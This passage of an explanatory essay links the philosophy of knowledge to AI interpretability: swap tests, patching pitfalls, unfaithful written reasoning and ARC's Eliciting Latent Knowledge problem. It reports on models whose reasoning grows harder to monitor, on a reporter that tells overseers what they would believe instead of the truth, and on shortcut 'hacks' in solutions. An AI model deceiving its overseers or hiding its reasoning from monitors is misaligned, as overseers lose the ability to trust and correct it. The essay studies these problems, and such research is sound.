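However, the network would also output 12 if that location held the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 5 + 6) or of the first and third (4 + 2 + 6). The three predictions agree because each number in the second list is exactly 3 higher than in the first. If the second list were 4, 6 and 9, the predictions would be 13, 16 and 15. A network can pass a single swap by luck, just as it can answer a single question correctly by luck. The definition therefore requires every swap to succeed.

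Real networks seldom pass every swap. Researchers therefore report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network answers as the procedure would:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, V from s) = H(b, V from s)]

Here b is the question the network receives, s is the question that supplies the replacement for the variable V, and the sum covers all n swaps tested. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

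Suppose a model correctly names the state capital when given Dallas, Oakland and Miami. It identifies the state each time, but for Dallas it also has a direct link from the city to the capital that is strong enough to determine the answer.

| City in the question | State taken from | Procedure's answer | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | **Austin** |
| Dallas | Miami | Tallahassee | **Austin** |
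| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Austin |
| Oakland | Miami | Tallahassee | Tallahassee |
| Miami | Dallas | Austin | Austin |
| Miami | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The model matches the procedure in four of the six swaps, so its interchange accuracy is 67%. If the researchers also count the three swaps that replace a state with itself, it matches in seven of nine, or 78%. A model with only direct links would score 0% without those three swaps and 33% with them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not determine which swaps to include. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a list of the swaps counted.

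A model can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on swap tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right output for all four possible inputs but matches the proposed procedure in only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%.

A low score can also mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example with two inputs, P and Q, each 0 or 1. The network has to output "true" only if both are 1. It calculates two internal numbers:

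h₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q
h₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the researchers guess that h₁ stands for P. They run the network with P = 0 and Q = 1, and replace h₁ with its value when both inputs are 1. If the guess were right, the network would now output "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". The guess is wrong because h₁ and h₂ each mix P and Q. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals P, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals Q. When the researchers swap the values of these combinations instead, the network passes the test every time. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds suitable combinations automatically.

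Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what a variable represents. In another experiment, they trained a language model to judge inference between sentences that differ in one word. One part of the network passed every swap and seemed to represent whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that this part stored the two words, not the relation between them.

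### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Some tasks may have no middle step as clear as "Texas". A child who works out 226 − 68 on paper subtracts digit by digit and borrows where necessary. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure that Llama3-8B and three other open language models use to solve such problems, and found a large collection of partial rules.

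They first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for arithmetic. Those parts accounted for 96% of the performance when they replaced all other activations with their averages. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. A typical neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. The model outputs the number with the most combined support from these neurons.

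As a simplified example, suppose one rule puts the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 180. A second uses the last digits, 6 and 8, to give a result ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third gives a remainder of 2 when the result is divided by 3, which leaves only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the explanation by removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on questions where the rule applies, and by less on other questions. Other rules still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. Removing neurons from several rules relevant to the same question lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant rules.

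Questions the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than questions it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less, so the mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. The researchers note that they defined the types of rule themselves and may have missed patterns that people do not easily recognise. They also note that these models read a number like 226 as a single symbol, so a model that reads each digit separately might calculate differently.

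These rules leave less to luck than BERT's word-overlap rule. Whether two sentences share words has little to do with whether one follows from the other, but an even number minus an even number must be even, so any odd answer is wrong. A model that reaches 158 by combining enough such rules is right for mathematical reasons, even though it never carries out the method taught in school.

### Goldman's causal theory and deviant chains

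Swapping Texas for California tests whether the model's answer has the right kind of cause. The causal condition in Alvin Goldman's 1967 theory of knowledge requires that a belief have the right kind of cause too. Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona fails this condition, because Brown being in Barcelona had no influence on Smith.

The fact need not cause the belief directly. A woman can know that she will go into town tomorrow because her intention causes both the trip and her belief, even though a future trip cannot cause a present belief. If a belief rests on inference, Goldman also requires the person to have correctly reconstructed the important links in the causal chain.

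That requirement deals with causal chains that start and end in the right places but go wrong in between. In one of Goldman's examples, a reporter observes an event and writes it up accurately, but a misprint inserts the word "not" into the newspaper story. A reader overlooks it and comes to believe the truth. The event caused the belief through the reporter and the newspaper, but the reader does not know that it happened. Philosophers call such a connection a *deviant causal chain*. In Donald Davidson's best-known example, which concerns action, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber's wish makes him drop the man, but he does not do so intentionally.

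A model could contain a chain like the newspaper reader's. Suppose it wrongly places Dallas in Oklahoma and also wrongly takes Austin to be the capital of Oklahoma. It will answer the Dallas question correctly because the two errors cancel out. This is intervening luck, as with the stopped clock, but inside the model. A question about Tulsa would expose it, since the model would again answer "Austin". (Written reasoning can contain false steps too, but it need not reflect what happens inside the model.)

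### A causal condition for a model

Goldman's idea suggests an anti-luck condition that researchers can test. A model's correct output meets the condition if it depends on an internal variable that represents the relevant fact, and if it changes correctly when researchers change that variable. In the Dallas case, the variable must represent Texas, the answer must depend on it, and replacing Texas with California must change the answer to "Sacramento".

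Each part of the condition is necessary. The model that places Dallas in Oklahoma has an internal variable that affects the answer, but its content is wrong. A variable can also have the right content without affecting the answer. Researchers often look for content with a *probe*, a classifier trained to read information, such as the name of the state, from a model's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe succeeds even though the information it finds doesn't affect the output. A successful probe for "Texas" therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

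The condition should not always require two steps. If a reliable page states that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that has learned this sentence can answer from memory, and that answer can be knowledge. The relevant internal variable is then the stored fact about Dallas. But a model that only associates cities that often appear together might well answer "Philadelphia" when asked for the capital of the state containing Pittsburgh, though the capital is Harrisburg. If it answers "Austin" for Dallas in the same way, its output depends on how often the names occur together, which is not what makes the answer correct.

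For arithmetic, the relevant fact may be spread over many variables, such as the range of the result and its last digit. The condition can allow this, as long as changing those variables changes the answer appropriately. Goldman limited his original theory to empirical facts because he thought the older analysis of knowledge was adequate for other truths, such as those of arithmetic. The condition for a model also covers arithmetic, since an output can depend in the right way on the two numbers in the question.

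Fierro and colleagues connect a related test with the virtue definition of knowledge, which requires a true belief to come from something that aims at truth. They discuss earlier work that used the same filter as Yang and colleagues, dropping questions a model could answer without the essential information. They see this as a step towards separating virtuous answers from guesses, but say that catching all the guesses requires a closer look at the model's inner workings.

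The condition covers only part of the causal chain. Before a model can represent Dallas as being in Texas, someone has to write that down, and training has to store it in the weights. Suppose a novelist invents a town called Harlan Creek and sets it in Texas. A real Harlan Creek also happens to exist in Texas, but neither the novelist nor any page in the model's training data mentions it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Harlan Creek, the model uses Texas as an intermediate step and answers "Austin". Replacing Texas with California in the model's internal state changes the answer to "Sacramento", so the output passes the test. But the model's answer about the real town is still true by accident, because nothing connects that town with what the model learned.

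Changing the model's internal state cannot reveal this problem. A researcher would have to trace the training data back to the novel, which is possible for an open model like OLMo but seldom for a commercial one. Conversely, a model trained only on accurate atlases may still answer by association. To know the answer, a model must both acquire its information about the world in a sound way and derive the answer from that information in a sound way.

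### Pathways that only the experiment opens

Activation patching can make a variable look important when the model never normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers replace only one direction in the activations, meaning one particular combination of the numbers. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is the reading along it, patching from question A into question B gives

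new activations = activations for B + (p_A − p_B)v

Suppose the activations contain two separate directions, u and w. The reading along u is 0 for cities in Texas and 2 for cities in California, but no later part of the network responds to it. The reading along w is 0 for every city, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "Sacramento". Neither direction normally affects the answer. A researcher patches along the diagonal between them, from Oakland into Dallas. This changes both readings for Dallas from 0 to 1, so the model answers "Sacramento". The patch used a difference in u to activate w, a dormant pathway, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the diagonal is where the model stores the state.

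Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a real language model doing a task that requires keeping track of names in a sentence. A direction in one layer seemed to record a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found the effect with stored facts. Editing a place where the old fact was never stored can sometimes make a model state a new one.

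The condition survives this objection because it requires the answer to depend on the variable when the model runs normally, not only to change when somebody alters the variable. In the example, a researcher can test u and w separately. Changing u does not affect the answer, and w has the same value for every city, so neither variable both carries the state and affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching. In the same naming task, they found another direction that does record the position, and they confirmed its role with further experiments.

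The researcher's own belief can be a Gettier case here. Someone who patches only the misleading direction may conclude that the model tracks the position of names. That conclusion is true and the evidence for it looks good, but the experiment would have given the same result if the model had not used this information.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing one component activated a backup that normally does nothing. The output then hardly changes, even though the model did depend on the component. Similarly, a pupil who learns the date of the Battle of Hastings from her teacher knows it from her teacher, even if her brother would have told her had the teacher been ill. If removing a variable leaves the answer unchanged, researchers should therefore check whether something else has taken its place.

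### Mappings that fit any procedure

Another problem is that researchers choose τ, which translates activations into terms like "Texas", to fit the network. If τ can be any function, it can perform most of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can then be mapped to any procedure. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, but the mappings still reached 100% interchange accuracy.

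Suppose a model has separate links from Dallas to Austin, from Houston to Austin and from Oakland to Sacramento, and its internal state records only the city. A researcher defines the mapping τ so that the codes for Dallas and Houston both count as "Texas" and the code for Oakland counts as "California". Replacing the code for Dallas with the one for Oakland changes the answer to "Sacramento", and every other swap works as well. The model passes a test for two-step reasoning, although the grouping of Dallas with Houston comes from the researcher's mapping and not from the model.

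One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as the weighted sums that recovered P and Q. This excludes the worst cases, but it is hard to say how simple a mapping must be. The hypothesis that h₁ alone stood for P failed because its mapping was too simple. Sutter and colleagues' results show the problem with mappings that are too flexible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in the 1980s, when he argued that, given a loose enough mapping, any ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain basic kind.

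Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network that cannot have the structure they are looking for. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan software found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that many methods for explaining networks, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. If a mapping finds "Texas" equally well in a random network, finding it in a trained model is not evidence of two-step reasoning.

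Researchers can also test a prediction that the mapping was not fitted to. Suppose they edit a model so that it gives El Paso as the capital of Texas. Its answers to the Dallas and Houston questions should both change if it reaches them by way of Texas, but they will stay the same if it has a separate link for each city. Yang and colleagues mention such edits as one reason to care about two-step reasoning, since correcting a single fact will not change combined facts that a model has stored separately.

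The objection is weaker against the swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the Texas and California features from the kinds of text that activate them, and fixed the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they did not search for a mapping that would produce "Sacramento". But the features come from an imperfect copy of the model, so the labels may be only roughly right.

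### How complete an account can be

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has worked better, but not yet reliably enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published a year earlier, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

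Others remain more optimistic about full explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the older programme is still viable, and points to progress in finding simple and accurate circuits. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He reports that ordinary design changes make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of one kind of image model easy to interpret. His broader working hypothesis is that even very large models are mostly legible.

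Researchers can meet the causal condition without fully explaining how the model reached its answer. To show that an answer depended on Texas, they need to identify one variable and show that the model used it. Showing that nothing else mattered is much harder, because the unexplained part of the network might contain a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", or a backup that would have produced the same answer.

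Newer tools that describe internal activity in words are good for finding candidates for the variable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe another's activations in text and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions become more informative during training, although the training doesn't explicitly reward accuracy about what the activations mean. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved tool for identifying the intermediate items a model uses in its reasoning. If such a tool produces the word "Texas" while the model works on the Dallas question, researchers still have to replace Texas with another state in the model's activations to find out whether the answer depended on it.

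## Correct results with a false explanation

A pupil simplifies the fraction 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, and gets the right answer, 1/4, from a wrong rule. There are 360 fractions below 1 made of two-digit numbers without zeros, where the top number ends in the digit that the bottom number starts with. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them. The pupil has reached a true conclusion through a false step, as Smith did when he reasoned about the coins in Jones's pocket.

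A language model that writes out its reasoning can also give a correct result with a false explanation, which brings it close to Gettier's own examples. However, it can write a step that it never used.

### Tuning programs and explaining why

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared a model's results with its explanations in two engineering tasks. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of a trial's ten rounds, the model received measurements from a running system, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting the system's performance, chose one change from a fixed list, and then received new measurements.

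In one task, the model had to speed up ten small numerical programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. It chose from 12 hints, such as vectorising a loop, which means processing several numbers at once. It received only rough indicators of the processor's activity, such as how often data was missing from the fastest memory (the cache). In the other task, the model chose from 24 changes to the hyperparameters (the settings that control training) of a small image classifier, and it received direct information about how training was going.

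Chacón Sartori scored the change and the explanation separately. A change succeeded if it improved the result, and an explanation was *grounded* if the measurements then changed as the model had predicted. For example, the explanation that a lower learning rate would stabilise training was grounded if the measures of stability improved.

| Task | Successful changes | Grounded explanations | Gap |
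| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Hyperparameters | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

If both scores cover the same rounds, at least 31% of the compiler rounds combined a successful change with an ungrounded explanation. In one program, jacobi-2d, the model recommended vectorising to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. The hyperparameter task produced the opposite failure. The model correctly wrote that switching to another training method had made training unstable, and it limited the size of the updates in response. The classifier's error measure on held-out images then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

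The grounding scores are rough, and Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points. A measurement can change for an unrelated reason, and a correct explanation can involve something that none of the indicators measure. The second problem probably affects the compiler task more, so some of its "ungrounded" explanations may have been true. The tasks also differed in the number of options and in how much good advice the training data contained, so the study cannot show that poor visibility caused the reversal. Two tasks are too few to show how common either gap is. In a side experiment on the compiler programs, which varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, average success never rose above 33.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the 72%.

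Chacón Sartori describes the success on jacobi-2d as epistemic luck. But the study's own explanation for such successes, that the model had absorbed decades of sound rules of thumb about compilers, counts against this. If vectorising simple loops usually makes them faster, a model that follows this rule is not lucky to succeed, even though its remark about the cache is wrong.

The study also concludes that the models lack a proper *basing relation*, which holds when someone believes or does something for a particular reason. The failed hyperparameter changes are weak evidence for this, since a doctor can prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis and find that the drug doesn't work. A side result is more suggestive. When the models reasoned at greater length, mismatches between results and explanations fell from 50% to 20% but performance did not improve, so better explanations apparently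 did not lead to better choices.

### Olympiad answers with unsound solutions

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a grader can go through a solution line by line. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions that two open models from early 2025, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote for 146 competition problems. The final answer was right for 117 of the 146 (80.1%), but only 58 of those 117 solutions were sound throughout. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, but none of those solutions was sound.

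Mahdavi and colleagues had found even lower rates on 455 problems shortlisted for the same olympiad, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Of the solutions with a correct final answer, 12.5% were correct throughout for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and 0% for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0.

Not all of these right answers are like Smith's belief about the coins. Guo and colleagues' graders counted guessing as one type of error, as when a model finds a pattern in a few small cases and states it as a general result. The pattern may well be true, and then the solution has a gap but no false step. Calculation errors and misused inequalities are closer to Smith's case because they put a false statement into the solution.

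The same caution applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which looked for "hacks", or shortcut solutions, by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions and put the share of hacks in mathematics at 45.9%. An automatic auditor had flagged 31% of the mathematics solutions in a larger collection. Correcting for its false alarms and misses raised that figure to about 37%.

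These failures no longer show a limit on what models can do. The strongest current models produce proofs that a computer checks step by step. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, so an accepted proof cannot depend on a false step, although the formal statement can still differ from the question someone meant to ask. No such checker exists for an explanation of why a program runs faster.

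### Whether the written step produced the answer

Suppose two language models answer that 16/64 is 1/4, and both write that they crossed out the sixes. Only one of them got the answer this way. Asked to simplify 16/63, it would cross out the sixes again and wrongly answer 1/3. Its correct answer about 16/64 has Gettier's structure because it fails the no-false-lemma condition and is correct by intervening luck.

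The other model divided both numbers by 16 in its internal processing and produced the sentence about the sixes afterwards. If asked to simplify 16/63, it would leave the fraction unchanged. The false sentence had no effect on its answer, so the answer must be judged by the method the model actually used, which is sound here. In another case, the model could have relied on a memorised answer or a shortcut, and a flawless written explanation would not make that method any better.

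People also give reasons that played no part in what they did. Chacón Sartori cites 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people why they preferred one item to another. The answers were plausible but did not reflect how people had chosen.

Researchers can test whether a written step had any effect by changing it. *LIFT* (2025) gives a simple measure. A model receives a question q, writes the reasoning r and gives the answer a. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same reasoning with step i altered, the influence of that step is

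log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. If altering the line about the sixes lowers the probability of "1/4" from 0.9 to 0.1, the influence is log 9, or about 2.2. If the probability only falls to 0.88, the influence is about 0.02, and the line did almost nothing.

*LIFT* counts reasoning as "faithful" if the answer depends on it in this way. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also requires the reasoning to be correct. For Gettier cases, it is better to assess correctness and influence separately, since a false step matters only if it influenced the answer.

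Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested individual steps more closely. They gave small open models a list of facts about invented names and asked questions that took two to six look-ups, such as finding the teacher of the guardian of a certain person. The models wrote down the result of each look-up before answering. For each step, the researchers prepared a different result that would lead to a known different answer. They then made the change in two ways:

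- With a *text edit*, they replaced the name in the written step and let the model continue from there.
- With an *internal patch*, they left the text alone and patched in the activations for that name from a run in which the step had the other result.

With Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases and the internal patch did so in 76.9%. Patches at random places in the text did so about 11% of the time. Most of the written steps therefore contributed to the answer.

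The text edit may exaggerate this, because a model can follow an altered line even if it did not rely on the original one. The gap between the two tests was widest on two-step questions, at 20 points, perhaps because the model could answer many of them without using what it had written. But the internal patch may miss some influence. Even when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the question, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases.

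A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps as the questions got longer. The internal patch worked in 68% of cases with two steps and 30% with six. The larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Two small models from one family, doing artificial look-ups, are weak evidence for any general rule about size. The experiment also used only runs with correct answers and did not check whether false steps had led to any of them.

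The same method could test what happened in the compiler task. A researcher could change the written hypothesis from cache misses to another problem that vectorising would not help with, and let the model choose again. If it still chose to vectorise, the remark about the cache probably had little influence on the choice. The result would not be conclusive, because the model might have ignored the altered hypothesis because it was wrong.

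### Hard problems solved without written steps

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls this a problem for oversight, because developers often check on a model by reading its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

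The institute measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests reached about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider range of tasks, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes.

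The trend will probably continue. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), found that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without written steps.

This affects how much we can infer from a false line in a correct solution. If a student could do the problem in ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra may not have needed its written steps, so a false one is weak evidence that the answer was lucky. If the problem would take a student several days, the model probably did depend on what it wrote, and a false line is more likely to have played a part. Even on the easy problem, though, the model may have used its written steps without needing them.

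A user can be in a Gettier case however the model reached its answer. Suppose an engineer reads that vectorising will reduce cache misses and therefore believes that the program will run faster. The belief is true and the engineer had a respectable reason for it, but it depends on the false claim about cache misses. The model may have chosen the change by a sound rule about loops, but the engineer never learned that rule. An engineer who ignored the explanation and trusted the model's record on similar programs would not rely on the false claim, though a success rate of 72% is weak support for a belief.

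### Knowledge from a slightly false step

A person can sometimes know a conclusion even though they inferred it from a false premise. In 2005, the philosopher Ted Warfield described a speaker who brings 100 handouts to a talk, counts 53 people in the audience with some care, and concludes that there are enough handouts. There are actually 52 people, because one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. The speaker's premise is false, but it seems clear that the speaker knows there are enough handouts.

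A strict no-false-lemma condition would rule this out. Some philosophers reply that the speaker's knowledge also rests on weaker claims that the count supports, such as that there are about 53 people in the room. These claims are true and are enough for the conclusion. One may object that the speaker never considered any weaker claim and simply compared 53 with 100.

On either view, it matters that the speaker has so many spare handouts. If the speaker counts c people, could easily be wrong by up to e, and has H handouts, the belief that there are enough is safe when c + e is no greater than H. Here the count is 53, the possible error is 3 and there are 100 handouts, so the belief is safe. If the speaker had brought exactly 53 handouts, the conclusion would still be true, because 52 people came. But the speaker would not know it, since missing two people would have been about as easy as counting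 one twice. Smith has no such margin for error, because "Jones will get the job" is not a slightly inaccurate version of some truth that he had evidence for and that would support his conclusion.

A model can be in the same position as the speaker. Suppose it calculates that 412 photographs of 5 megabytes each take up 2,080 megabytes, and concludes that they will fit on a 4,000-megabyte card. The correct total is 2,060 megabytes, so the photographs do fit. If the model's arithmetic errors are usually this small, its total is close enough to the truth that the conclusion can be knowledge, in whatever sense a model's output can be.

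The verdict changes if the model also tends to add or drop a digit. It could then easily have written 20,600 megabytes and concluded that the photographs would not fit, so it was only by luck that its actual error was small. Whether a false step is close enough to the truth therefore depends on all the errors the model could easily have made, not only the one it made.

Few of the flawed olympiad solutions can be excused this way. Olympiad answers are usually exact values, so a slightly wrong number in an intermediate step normally makes the answer wrong. If the answer is still right, a second error may have cancelled the first, as when a model places Dallas in Oklahoma and takes Austin to be Oklahoma's capital.

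The compiler task leaves room for small errors, because a change only has to make the program faster. If the model had predicted 5% fewer cache misses and the true figure had been 4%, its explanation would have been false but close enough to support the choice. On jacobi-2d, however, the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so no slightly weaker claim about the cache would have been both true and a reason to vectorise. If the model still had a good basis for vectorising, it was a general rule about loops, and its knowledge would have come from that rule rather than from the false explanation.

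## A reporter that says what a human observer would believe

The engineer who read the false remark about the cache could time the program to confirm that it ran faster. Sometimes people cannot check even the result, and have to rely on a model's account of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how to train a model to answer honestly in such cases. The problem is now known by the report's title.

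### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault's defences are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a *predictor*, a model that uses the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to such videos.

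A video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must account for the theft somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, though they don't formally define knowledge. To access this information, they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

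People train the reporter on situations they understand well enough to label, and hope that it will also answer correctly in situations they don't understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* gets its answer from the predictor's internal state. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
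- A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The predictor has an internal state z and predicts a video v(z). H(v, a) is the answer a person would give after seeing the video v and the actions a. The direct translator computes T(z), where T translates the internal state into human terms. The human simulator computes H(v(z), a). The training labels also come from H, so the simulator matches every label if the predicted video is accurate, while the translator matches every correct label.

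| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | A diamond, with obvious signs of tampering | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | **Yes** (wrong) | No | **Yes** (wrong) |

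If the training data contain only situations like the first three, both reporters score 100%. Adding the fourth lowers the translator's score, because its correct answer is marked wrong.

The BERT runs had also learned different rules despite nearly identical scores, but HANS could expose the difference because people knew the right answers to its questions. With a perfect fake, the evaluator has no right answer to compare with the reporter's.

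### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper, as a game. One player proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other looks for a possible situation in which the training would still produce a bad reporter.

**The person who plans the deception could write the labels.** Suppose a person could think of 100 ways to mislead the camera. An operator chooses number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. If the operator writes the labels, a reporter that imitates this observer will get some of them wrong. However, a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all 100, would score as well as the translator but still miss any deception that depends on something no human understands.

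Penalising a reporter's complexity might favour the translator, because a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only the meanings of a few concepts, such as "diamond". But the translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or physical fields, the translator may need a very long definition to pick out a diamond. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so the simulator is simpler than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

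One strategy is to penalise the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can stop once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The penalty should therefore favour the translator. The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. In that case, what people will believe is settled before whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops when it finds *either* that the diamond will stay *or* that people will believe it will stay can then answer sooner than the translator.

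Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is real or a perfect fake, while the translator's answer changes. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick which situation to describe, among those that fit the video.

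These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Ordinary training might still produce a translator in practice. ARC wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and in 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that one exists.

### Whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

The 2021 report includes an everyday example of what matters here. A chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Normally this is because nothing has happened to it. If someone has swapped it for an identical chair, it looks the same because that person chose a good match. Christiano developed this idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method has three steps:

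1. Collect situations in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor, with its particular weights, predicts a diamond on camera in these situations. One explanation might be that the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When the predictor again predicts a diamond on camera, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

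If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. This is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because the atoms normally stay in place only if nothing large disturbs them.

More formally, let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in situation x, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted situations. For a new situation x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal reasons explain. This differs from testing whether the input is unusual, because a model may process a strange-looking input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way.

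The method would make "right for the right reason" testable, but in 2022 ARC did not have an adequate definition of an explanation. It also acknowledged that finding the explanations might be impossible.

One of the toy problems it proposed is very close to a Gettier case. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Sensors watch the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. Someone who sees this timing can infer that the path between the sensors is clear. If two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing by coincidence, and the path happens to be clear anyway, the conclusion is true by intervening luck. A successful anomaly detector would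 flag this case.

However, a normal reason is not always a good one. The Covid networks' normal reason for a positive diagnosis was largely the lettering on the X-ray, so a detector fitted to their training data would classify diagnoses based on it as normal. An abnormal reason can also be good. In another of ARC's examples, a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true. If it has always answered "yes" because of the first statement, a "yes" based on the second is abnormal but may be just as sound.

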